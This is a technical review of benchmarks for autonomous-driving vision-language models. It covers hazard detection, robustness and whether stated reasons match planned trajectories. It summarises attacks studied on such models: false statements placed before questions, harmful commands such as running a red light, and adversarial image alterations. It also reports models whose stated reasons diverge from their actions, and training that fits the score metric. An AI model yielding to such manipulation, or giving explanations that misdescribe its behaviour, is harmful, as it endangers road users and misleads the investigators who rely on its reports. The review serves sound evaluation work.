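Object detectors learn a fixed list of classes, and a kangaroo or a drifting cloud of smoke may not be on it. AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024), in *COOOL*, collected over 200 dashcam videos of such "out-of-label" hazards alongside ordinary ones. Entrants in the COOOL challenge had to determine when the driver began to react, which objects were hazardous, and what they were. For the second task, the score on each video discourages guessing:

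Score = hazards correctly chosen / larger of (real hazards, hazards chosen)

If a scene has one real hazard and a model chooses all three candidates, it gets one third of a point.

COOOL is easier than the problem on the road in one important respect, because entrants received boxes drawn around the candidate objects. They didn't have to notice that an unlabelled object existed, which is much of the difficulty. Most scenes had about three candidates at the moment the driver reacted. Entrants could also time the driver's reaction without finding the hazard, since a change in how the boxes move can reveal that the car is braking. The organisers' baseline uses that clue.

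The videos also come from different parts of the world and vary in quality, according to *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which describes an entry in the challenge. A failure on a kangaroo clip might therefore be due to the animal, the unfamiliar road or the video quality.

In the follow-up challenge, systems had to write incident reports. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 700 videos that combines COOOL with two other collections. Before writing a report, a system can answer smaller questions about when the incident began, what kind it was, who was involved and how severe it was.

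The second-placed entry of 29 came from the Japanese company Turing. Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*, found that giving a VLM the whole video was expensive and often missed the critical event. Their system splits the work into stages:

1. A VLM captions one frame in every ten, or three per second, and lists objects such as pedestrians and animals.
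2. A language model reads the captions and picks the frame where the incident happens.
3. A VLM examines frames around that moment and writes the report.

The researchers ran the last stage with several time windows, from 0.4 to 4 seconds on either side of the chosen frame, and used another language model to merge the resulting reports. This design reduces computation, but the second stage works only from text. If the captions leave out a small animal at the roadside, the system may examine the wrong part of the video. Each captioned frame also came with a heat map of where a driver was looking, so the system had human help in locating the hazard that it would not have in a driverless car.

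The leaderboard scores measure how closely a report matches reference texts, and they can't reliably rank the best entries. Turing scored 0.1498 and the winner 0.1518. When three people compared Turing's drafts without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference between drafts scoring 0.1449 and 0.1498, a gap more than twice the one between Turing and the winner. Some reports also confused left with right, which may be a small fault in a summary for an accident researcher but would be serious in advice to a planner about which way to swerve.

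### Waymo's rare-event driving test

Waymo's test, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses trajectories instead of questions. It contains 4,021 twenty-second recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what the rules found. The categories include debris, emergency vehicles and pedestrians crossing where something blocks the view, as on the example street. The rules rely largely on Waymo's object detection and tracking, so the collection may contain few hazards that those systems missed. A separate search with Gemini, Google's general model, may catch some of them.

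Human raters scored three possible trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's plan earns a rated trajectory's full score s if it stays close enough, and less if it strays:

Score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here e is the larger of two ratios, one measured along the road and the other across it. Each ratio is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. The final result is the average of the best match among the three trajectories at three seconds and the best match at five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

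These tolerances are generous for the example street. At 38 km/h, a plan may differ from a rated trajectory by 3.9 metres along the road after three seconds and 7.0 metres after five. Suppose the raters gave a 10 to the recorded driver, who stopped at 18 metres. Plan A from the earlier example reaches 21 metres, and if it stops there it also scores 10, although it would drive through the place where the pedestrian is crossing. Plan A would keep its 10 even if the raters had given a 2 to a trajectory similar to it, because only the best match counts.

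| System | Reported | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | October 2025 | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | October 2025 | 7.736 |
| Poutine | October 2025 | 7.986 |
| RAP | January 2026 | 8.043 |
| DriveMA-4B | October 2026 | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adaptive guidance | October 2026 | 8.135 |

The best score in the table rose by only 0.15 in a year. Some of the gains may also come from fitting the metric, since Poutine used the score itself as a training reward. *FROST-Drive* (2026), which also trained on the score, reports 7.856 with an average displacement error of 2.54 metres over three seconds. RAP's error was 1.17 metres, yet its score was only 0.19 higher.

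The top result is encouraging for transfer between vehicles. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on data from a different vehicle with a different camera arrangement, and that fixed rules convert Waymo's images and the resulting plan. The model received no further training. But the system also includes a controller trained on Waymo frames, so its score doesn't show how well Alpamayo transfers on its own.

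The test could also measure how well models perform in new cities, because some cities appear only in the test set, but Xu and colleagues don't give scores by city and the city names are anonymised. The raters chose frames in which the car had already begun to respond, and each model receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. A model could therefore continue braking without detecting the reason for it. Running the models on black images would show how often this happens.

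### Recognising that a scene is unfamiliar

If a vehicle could detect that a scene was unlike its training data, it could slow down or hand over control before the model made a mistake. AlShami and colleagues outline several ways to detect unfamiliar scenes. In open-set recognition, a classifier can reject an object as belonging to none of its known classes. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for familiar scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar one. Amini and colleagues built an autoencoder into a driving model in 2018.

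Another approach compares embeddings:

Novelty of a scene = distance from its embedding to the nearest training scene's embedding

The designer sets a threshold using familiar scenes left out of training. If 1% of those exceed the threshold, a car that checks every five seconds will raise about seven false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the car miss more unfamiliar scenes.

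A novelty detector can supplement a hazard test but can't replace it, because novelty is different from danger. An unusual building can greatly change the embedding of the whole image, while a small animal on the road may hardly change it. A parked van might look entirely familiar even when a pedestrian is behind it.

For a VLA, it is also unclear which training data to compare against. The language model may have learned about kangaroos from millions of web pages and captioned photographs, while the part that produces the trajectory may never have trained on a road with a kangaroo. Such a model could name the animal correctly and still plan badly around it.

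A fluent answer from a VLM does not show that the scene resembles its training data. The model generates likely words whatever the image shows, and its wording need not become more tentative when the scene is new.

Asking a model whether an input is unfamiliar is a poor substitute for using a detector. Xing and colleagues told six models that they could decline to answer if they had not encountered relevant data in training. Dolphins, a driving model, never declined questions about traffic accidents, although it answered only 51.5% of them correctly when it was not given that option. GPT-4o-mini declined 87.9% of the accident questions, although it had answered 67.2% correctly without the option. At least 55% of the accident questions were therefore ones it had answered correctly but then declined. Neither model can consult a record of its training data, so these rates may mostly reflect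 how each responds to permission to decline. The main results do not include a rate for ordinary scenes, which would show whether unfamiliarity made any difference.

A model that reports being unsure of every answer can appear well calibrated. Xing and colleagues asked six models whether they were sure of their answers and gave credit when a model was right and sure or wrong and unsure. The highest score, 71.2%, went to one of the models trained on DriveLM. It answered only 35.5% of the questions correctly but earned credit by reporting that it was unsure of nearly all its answers.

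### False statements and unsafe commands

Text can reach a driving model from a passenger, a map service or another program in the car, and some of it will be wrong. Xing and colleagues placed a false statement before each question. On the example street, this would mean telling the model that the road is clear and then asking whether anyone is behind the van. They also tested harmful instructions, such as to ignore the traffic light, and images altered to mislead a model. The table gives accuracy on Japanese scenes, where false statements caused the largest drop for most of the models.

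| Model | Unaltered | False statement | Harmful instruction | Altered image, made using another model | Altered image, made with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 40.0% | 67.6% | 66.6% | Not tested |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 69.8% | 26.8% | 64.5% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| Dolphins | 56.2% | 31.0% | 50.1% | 54.8% | 3.2% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 53.0% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 16.7% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 33.7% | 30.5% | 34.3% | 33.5% | 3.4% |
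| EM-VLM4AD | 25.3% | 25.4% | 25.5% | 25.3% | 13.1% |

DriveLM-Agent scored only 7.3%, so it must usually have repeated the false statement. But the effect depends heavily on the questions. On British scenes, LLaVA-v1.6 lost only two points and Dolphins gained three.

The last two models in the table hardly react to text, but this doesn't necessarily make them resilient. On one set of questions about American and Singaporean scenes, DriveLM-Challenge scored exactly 48.47% whether it faced no interference, false statements, harmful instructions or images altered using another model. It was probably giving much the same answers each time, like the model in DriveBench that always replied "going ahead".

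Xing and colleagues found that harmful instructions had little effect on whether the model described the scene correctly. This result doesn't show whether the model would advise driving through a red light.

*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tests that more directly with SCD-Bench, a set of 5,043 questions. A safe reply corrects a false claim, refuses a dangerous command, or asks for clarification of a contradictory or unclear one. The table gives the share of safe replies.

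| Input | GPT-4o | InternVL2-8B | Molmo-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an object | 97.2% | 92.6% | 82.0% | 29.7% |
| False claim about the whole scene | 99.3% | 97.7% | 53.9% | 77.7% |
| Openly illegal command | 99.4% | 95.4% | 76.2% | 18.3% |
| Command that may be dangerous in context | 92.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Contradictory command | 68.3% | 14.3% | 50.1% | 0.4% |
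| Command about a missing or ambiguous object | 42.5% | 0.6% | 15.1% | 0.0% |

InternVL2-8B nearly always refused commands to run a red light, but it usually accepted commands such as "change lanes to the right and accelerate", which are dangerous only in some scenes. To refuse these, a model has to compare the command with the road, whereas it can recognise a command to run a red light as unsafe from the words alone. The three smallest models, with one to four billion parameters, gave safe replies less than 6% of the time on average, which is a concern because models that run in a vehicle have to be small.

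GPT-4o both graded the answers and got the best score, although its grades agreed with those of human engineers 99.74% of the time. A bigger weakness is that every input in these tasks calls for a correction, a refusal or a question. A model that refused every command would do very well on the dangerous ones, but it would be useless to a passenger who reasonably asks it to change lanes. Pairing each dangerous command with a scene in which the same command is safe would expose such a model.

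SCD-Bench also has 99 ethical dilemmas and scores models on how consistently they favour themselves, others or the greatest number. Phi-3.5-Vision got a perfect score by choosing the self-interested option every time. If that option was always listed first, as the paper's description suggests, a model that always picked the first option would also get a perfect score.

All the models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may resist false statements much better, so deployers should use these results to decide what to test, not to estimate current failure rates.

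### Deliberately altered images and signs

An attacker can make a model answer wrongly by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. When Xing and colleagues made such alterations with full access to LLaVA-v1.6, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.4% on all five question sets. When they created the alterations using a different model, LLaVA-v1.6 lost less than three percentage points on each set and GPT-4o-mini lost between two and six.

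The difference matters for models that anyone can download, because attackers have full access to them. A smaller student model running in the car would have different internal values, which may offer some protection, but a student trained to copy its teacher's internal features might also share its weaknesses. To find out, someone would have to test the student with attacks designed on the teacher.

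These experiments changed image files directly. An attacker outside the car would have to change something the camera sees, such as a sign, and the change would have to work from several distances and angles. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often an altered sign would mislead a model. Misleading text in a scene is a particular concern for VLMs because they can read it, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on such attacks.

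### What a test must sample

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to drive itself. Suppose a company wants to claim that its model recognises hazards in three cities, by day and night, on dry and wet roads. Those conditions form 12 combinations, and testing each one with Waymo's 11 categories of rare situation makes 132 cases.

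The number of clips needed for each case depends on the failure rate and confidence level being claimed. If a model fails on a share p of clips, the chance that it passes all n independent clips is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 clips with no failures, or about 39,600 clips for all 132 cases. Waymo's test set has 1,505 clips, which would be about 11 per case if they were spread evenly. An evaluator can use fewer clips by merging cases that affect the model in the same way, but has to show that they do.

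The clips also have to be independent. A thousand frames from one street test little more than that street, so whole streets, and ideally a whole city, should be kept out of training. The cameras should be mounted where they are on the production car.

Benchmarks that collect difficult scenes can't by themselves give a failure rate for ordinary driving. For that, the evaluator has to weight each case by how often it occurs:

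Overall failure rate = sum over cases of (share of driving × failure rate in that case)

The shares must come from ordinary recordings in the places where the car will operate. The overall rate should appear next to the rate for each case, because a rare case with a small weight can still involve a pedestrian's death.

The test should also include scenes just outside the approved conditions, such as a flooded street or a road beyond the city boundary, to check whether the system detects that it has left them. If passengers can type or speak to the model, the sample should include false and unsafe requests as well as reasonable ones. If they can't, testing passenger commands adds little, but signs and text from other programs could still give the model false information.

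## Whether stated reasons account for the trajectory

No test can cover every street, so engineers would like to use a model's stated reasons to predict what it will do on untested streets. That works only if the reasons are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the trajectory.

### Two conditions for a faithful reason

A faithful reason has to pass two counterfactual tests. First, changing the reason should change the trajectory. If an evaluator replaces "yield to the pedestrian" with "keep going, the lane is clear", the planned trajectory should cover more distance. Second, changing the object that the reason cites should change both the reason and the trajectory. If the evaluator edits the pedestrian out of the images, the reason should no longer mention a pedestrian and the trajectory should no longer include braking.

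Suppose a model computes its path directly from the images and then describes that path accurately. It would pass the object test, because the images determine both outputs, but fail the text test. A model that describes a nonexistent pedestrian and brakes because of that description would pass the text test but fail the object test.

The text test is necessary for Alpamayo because its Action Expert receives the images and past motion as well as the written reason. It can therefore base the path on those other inputs, with the reason having little effect.

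The text test has no obvious passing score, because a car shouldn't always follow its written reason. If the written reason is that the lane is clear but the camera shows a pedestrian in it, a safe planner would brake anyway.

### Editing the reason and keeping the images

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST (2026) report the most thorough test of both conditions in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The study covers four VLAs that connect their reasoning to the trajectory in different ways. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with movement tokens. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and passes a single "planning token" to a separate planner. The other two are Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, and AutoVLA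 and the Alpamayo models on 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings.

Each model first wrote its own reason. The researchers then replaced that text with an edited version and had the model produce a path from it, keeping the images and everything else unchanged. They kept the random seed the same because Alpamayo starts from noise and would otherwise plan a slightly different path each time. The table applies their edits to the example street, with invented wording.

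| Edit | Text that replaces "Yield because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the van" |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Give way, since someone on foot is coming out from behind the parked van |
| Rewritten by a language model | Accelerate because the pedestrian has stepped back |
| Negated with a template | The path is clear, so there is no need to yield |
| Swapped with another scene's reason | Nudge left to clear the traffic cones |
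| Filler | A row of full stops of the same length |
| Deleted | Nothing |

The paraphrase is the control. Even a harmless rewording can shift the path a little, because the model receives different tokens, so the researchers subtracted that shift:

Effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

The path change is the average displacement error (ADE) between the path the model produces from the edited text and the path it produces from its own text. If negating the reason moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres.

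Some models change their paths more readily than others, whatever the cause. Manalu and colleagues therefore also blanked the cameras and used the resulting change in each model's path as a scale for that model. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average, so an effect of 0.6 metres would be 18% of that. The table shows their published averages converted to this scale.

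| Model and recordings | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

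AutoVLA and ORION need some text where the reason usually goes, but its meaning has much less effect. Replacing AutoVLA's reason with full stops changed its path far more than replacing it with a reason from a different scene. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of meaning. Its largest response was to the rewritten reasons, which changed its path by 0.64 metres, or 19.5% of the change from camera blanking.

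Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasons and actions is weak. That seems right for AutoVLA and ORION. For Alpamayo 1.5, it depends on what the effect of changing the text is compared with. Blanking the cameras is a severe comparison because it removes the road, the lane markings and all the traffic at once, and one sentence would not be expected to matter as much. ADE also measures distance without direction, so 0.64 metres could be a sensible response to the new text or an arbitrary shift.

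### Whether the text pushes the car the right way

*VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, shows that changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons changes its planned trajectory, at least in simulation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted reasons while the model drove along an empty road in the simulator CARLA. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres.

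These changes are small in a single plan, but they accumulate. When the researchers inserted the text about a stopped car at every step of a closed-loop run, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. So an average shift of 0.64 metres in a single plan could matter a great deal if the same mistaken reason persists.

ORION's response to a stated reason did not depend on the reason's meaning. A braking reason that ORION had written itself shortened its planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet in normal driving, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going agreed with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and distance, generally more often than for the Alpamayo models. Comparing its reasons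 with its driving would therefore have given a reader no cause to suspect the problem.

CARLA's images look different from the real recordings on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, which probably makes the model rely less on the images and more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits. They also placed obstacles on the simulated road while telling the model that the road was clear, and found that the text's influence depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was. On the example street, a mistaken reason could then have the most influence where glare makes obstacles hardest to see.

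Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason moved its path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. *CausalDriveBench* also found that removing the reason left the path almost unchanged. Both findings make sense if the model can produce its usual path from the images and past motion alone, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. The reason can influence the path, but on most streets the car would probably drive the same way without it.

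### Removing the object that the reason cites

For the second condition, Manalu and colleagues took the object each model had given as its reason and removed it from every camera view. Software located the object and tracked it across frames, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model, ObjectClear, then filled in the background.

Incomplete removal would spoil the test, because a shadow or the red glow of a tail light could still reveal the removed vehicle. ObjectClear can remove such traces, and five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for two alternatives. The researchers also discarded scenes where traces remained, leaving 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

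The models then wrote a new reason and planned a new path from the edited images. None of the new reasons treated the removed object as still present. This is good evidence that the objects named in the reasons come from the images. The outcome is better than the black-image results for driving questions would suggest.

The paths did not always change with the stated reasons. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. When the truck was removed, its stated plan changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

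The models also still received the car's recent motion as input, so the path may have stayed the same only because the car was already braking when the clip was recorded. An evaluator could rule this out by starting the clip before the driver reacts.

A further control would remove something irrelevant, such as a tree on the other side of the road. If that changed the path as much as removing the pedestrian did, the model would be reacting to the editing rather than the hazard.

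### Stated direction on bending roads

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their unedited paths. In scenes where a model had stated that it would move left or right, they checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

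The Alpamayo result sounds alarming, but the measure has a problem. It uses the end of the path relative to the direction in which the car is pointing at the start, whereas a driver who nudges right moves right within the lane. On a curve these can differ:

Sideways shift caused by the road ≈ distance² / (2 × radius of the curve)

At 38 km/h, the car covers about 68 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the road moves the car about 4.6 metres to the left over that distance. If the car nudges half a metre to the right around an obstacle, its path still ends about 4.1 metres to the left, so the test counts this as a contradiction. On a straight road, the car may nudge right and then return to the middle of the lane, so the side it ends on means very little.

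This would explain why the Alpamayo results are so close to 50%. The paper's examples are mostly nudges around trucks and barricades, and the direction of a nudge has little to do with which way the road bends. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended 7.06 metres apart at the median, which looks more like turns at junctions. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the reason and the path can both follow it without either depending on the other, which would fit with how little the path changed when the researchers swapped the reason.

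Evidence from Alpamayo 1.5 itself suggests that lane position matters when comparing stated reasons with paths. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged by hand 150 of the model's reasons and the paths that went with them. They first set aside 50 unreliable reasons, most of which cited something the images didn't support. In 74 of the remaining 100 cases, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. Language models making the same comparison from raw coordinates had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.56 to 0.62. Adding the car's position relative to the lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82.

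The 74% covers changes of speed as well as direction, so it doesn't replace the figure of 71 in 155. It does suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons describe its paths considerably better than chance. Manalu and colleagues could check this by repeating their count using each path's largest sideways movement from the lane centre instead of its endpoint. Even at 74%, about a quarter of the reliable reasons came with a path that didn't match them.

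### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can have one of these properties without the other.

They describe a faithful model as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before:

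images and motion → description of the scene → justification → manoeuvre → path

On the example street, the description might mention a pedestrian at the edge of the van, the justification might say that the pedestrian may enter the lane, and the manoeuvre might be "yield". If someone changed "yield" to "keep lane", the path would have to change to match, because the images can affect the path only through this text.

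Testing this directly takes many interventions, so the researchers looked for something they could check in the model's ordinary outputs. They check five pairs of steps: the four neighbouring pairs in the chain, and also the justification against the path. Each check R is 1 if the later step fits the earlier one and 0 if it doesn't:

Consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

The result is 1 only if every pair fits. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model always gets 1 if the checks are perfect. When each step comes only from the step before it, all the relevant information in a later step can be traced to earlier ones, so a perfect checker will find no mismatch.

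A model could pass all five checks even if its text had no effect on its path, because it could plan the path directly from the images and write a matching description, justification and manoeuvre. Consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

The chain is also stricter than most engineers would want. "Yield to the pedestrian" doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian is or how hard to brake, so a path that depended on the text alone would be dangerously imprecise. Alpamayo's Action Expert therefore has good reason to read the images, but no model of that design can be fully faithful by this definition. A more realistic requirement is that the text includes the factors that mattered most, which the object-removal test examines.

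Foutter and colleagues also looked at whether better driving comes with better reasons. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and learns from a score. An annotator judged whether the two reasons differed and whether each one matched the scene. Sideways path errors fell most reliably when the reason had improved, but they also fell when neither reason matched the scene and when the older reason was better. The researchers call the link inconclusive. The 200 samples, divided into several groups, were too few to detect a moderate link.

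### Rewarding agreement between reasons and paths

Developers can train a model to make its reasons and paths agree. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA did this with a simple rule. The training software converts the planned path into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended behaviour from the written reason. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't interpret the reason.

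NVIDIA tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter version. A large model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference, and this grade served as a separate reward.

| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement with path | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
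| The same with a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasons, the reasons improved but matched the car's planned path less often. A team that graded the explanations by reading them would have seen progress, even though the explanations had become less reliable descriptions of the path. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasons and the path corrected this, and the path error also fell.

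*WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, reports that a reward for consistency raised agreement between the stated manoeuvre and the curvature of the path from 80.2% to 100%. Because the training rewarded the same comparison that the measure uses, the perfect score shows that the training worked but gives little evidence about anything it didn't reward.

Agreement can also improve without the path coming to depend on the reason, because the model may get better at predicting the path it is about to take and describe that. Comparing Alpamayo 1 with 1.5 gives some evidence that the path did come to depend more on the reason. Manalu and colleagues describe the released Alpamayo 1 as trained by imitation only, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The newer model responded about six times as strongly to negated reasons and nearly seven times as strongly to swapped ones. Nguyen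 and colleagues found a three- to fivefold difference in CARLA.

Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, but they also write that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger VLM and more training data. Manalu and colleagues, by contrast, write that the two models differ only in that final training. If the VLM and data do differ, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. NVIDIA could settle this by running the text edits on the four models in the table above, which differ only in their rewards.

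### Pinocchio and the response to rare hazards

Foutter and colleagues designed a more detailed reward around their five checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair of steps as consistent or inconsistent, and its labels matched the majority view of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a small model, Pinocchio, to predict those labels. On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent cases equally, was 87%.

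Reinforcement learning rewarded a driving model for smaller path errors and for increasing Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that each pair was consistent. The model trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | All five pairs consistent | Description fits the scene | Path fits the stated manoeuvre | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
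| Imitation only | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 6.12 |
| Reward for a small path error | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasons similar to the expert's | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 4.28 |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 4.32 |

Foutter and colleagues report gains in faithfulness of 4% over the best alternative and 18% over training on path error. These are percentage points of consistency, which they prove is not the same as faithfulness. Gemini also judged the final results, so a model that learned Gemini's habits would score well. Most of the gain was in the links to the path. Pinocchio scored lower on whether the description fitted the scene than training that rewarded reasons similar to the expert's, probably because description and scene were one of the two pairs it judged least accurately. Its path error was about 4% higher than after training on path error alone.

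The researchers expected faithful reasoning to be most valuable in rare situations. They took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to paint in hazards such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. A model passed if its stated reason and its path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other. The Pinocchio-trained model passed 7.6% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5 passed 4.6%.

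That ratio is based on only five passes in 66 scenes for one model and three in 65 for the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in the paths alone is larger. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 24.2% for the model trained only on path error and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5.

The low scores matter more than the ranking. In most scenes, every model failed to plan a suitable response to an added hazard that was meant to be obvious. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the scores probably understate how well they would respond to real hazards. Still, writing "yield" did not guarantee that a model would brake, and a test that only asked about the hazard would have scored the written answer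 as correct.

### Better driving without an explanation

A developer might argue that stated reasons don't need to account for the trajectory if reasoning makes the car drive better. NVIDIA's results offer some support for the claim that it does. On difficult scenes, the small Alpamayo model had an error of 0.994 metres when trained on paths alone, 0.928 metres when trained with short labels for the car's movements, and 0.868 metres when trained with reasons, so about half of the gain didn't need a written explanation. These errors were scored on the best of six paths over about six seconds. In closed-loop simulation of 75 difficult scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error.

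Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found no such benefit. They trained several copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 50,000 driving samples, leaving out different information each time. The text inputs in the table are the car's current state, its recent motion and its navigation goal. Scores are out of 100 and cover three seconds.

| Training and inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
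|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| No reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| No reasons and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasons, no recent motion | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasons, no text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

Giving the full model a contradictory decision from another scene barely changed its score (92.4 versus 92.2). Song and colleagues also mirrored the car's recent sideways movement. In every sample they inspected, the planned path switched sides while the written reason still described the correct turn. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the path comes mainly from the text inputs.

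The mirrored-motion test is strong evidence about the models trained in the study. The comparison of scores is weaker evidence because a model given no images did as well as the rest, so the test doesn't contain enough situations where seeing or reasoning would help. It also covers only three seconds, and a car's position after that time depends mostly on its current speed. NVIDIA's gains were also smaller over three seconds, at 3% on ordinary scenes and 8% on difficult ones, compared with 13% on difficult scenes over the longer period.

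The training reasons used by Song and colleagues may also have encouraged the separation. GPT-4.1 wrote them after seeing the path the human driver went on to take, so they justified a known outcome. NVIDIA asks its labellers for causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, although the labellers also use the later video to determine what the decision was.

Reasoning can thus be useful without explaining the trajectory. According to Tang and colleagues, written reasoning may help mainly during training, after which some systems shorten it or replace it with internal states that nobody can read. They note that such states could still be valuable if they help the car avoid collisions. A developer who uses reasoning this way needs evidence about the driving rather than results from text edits. Those results matter once someone relies on the text, such as an investigator after a crash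 or an engineer deciding which streets are safe to add.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to provide better reasons to learn from. A rule-based planner chooses the path and records its active constraints, the options it considered and its safety checks. Software turns that record into the training text. For the example street, the text would cite the pedestrian only if the pedestrian had constrained the planner's choice. A VLA trained on these examples could still predict the path from past motion and copy the style of the reasons, so it would need the same text-edit and object-removal tests as the other models.

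## What internal activations and attention maps can show

A written reason can misdescribe what produced the path, so engineers can also examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes. On the example street, they would want to know whether the activations represent the pedestrian behind the van, and whether that representation makes the car brake. Evidence for the first is much easier to get than evidence for the second.

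### Attention and gradient maps

An attention map displays the model's attention weights, usually as a heat map over the camera image. The network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into weights:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A gradient map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change an output, such as the planned speed.

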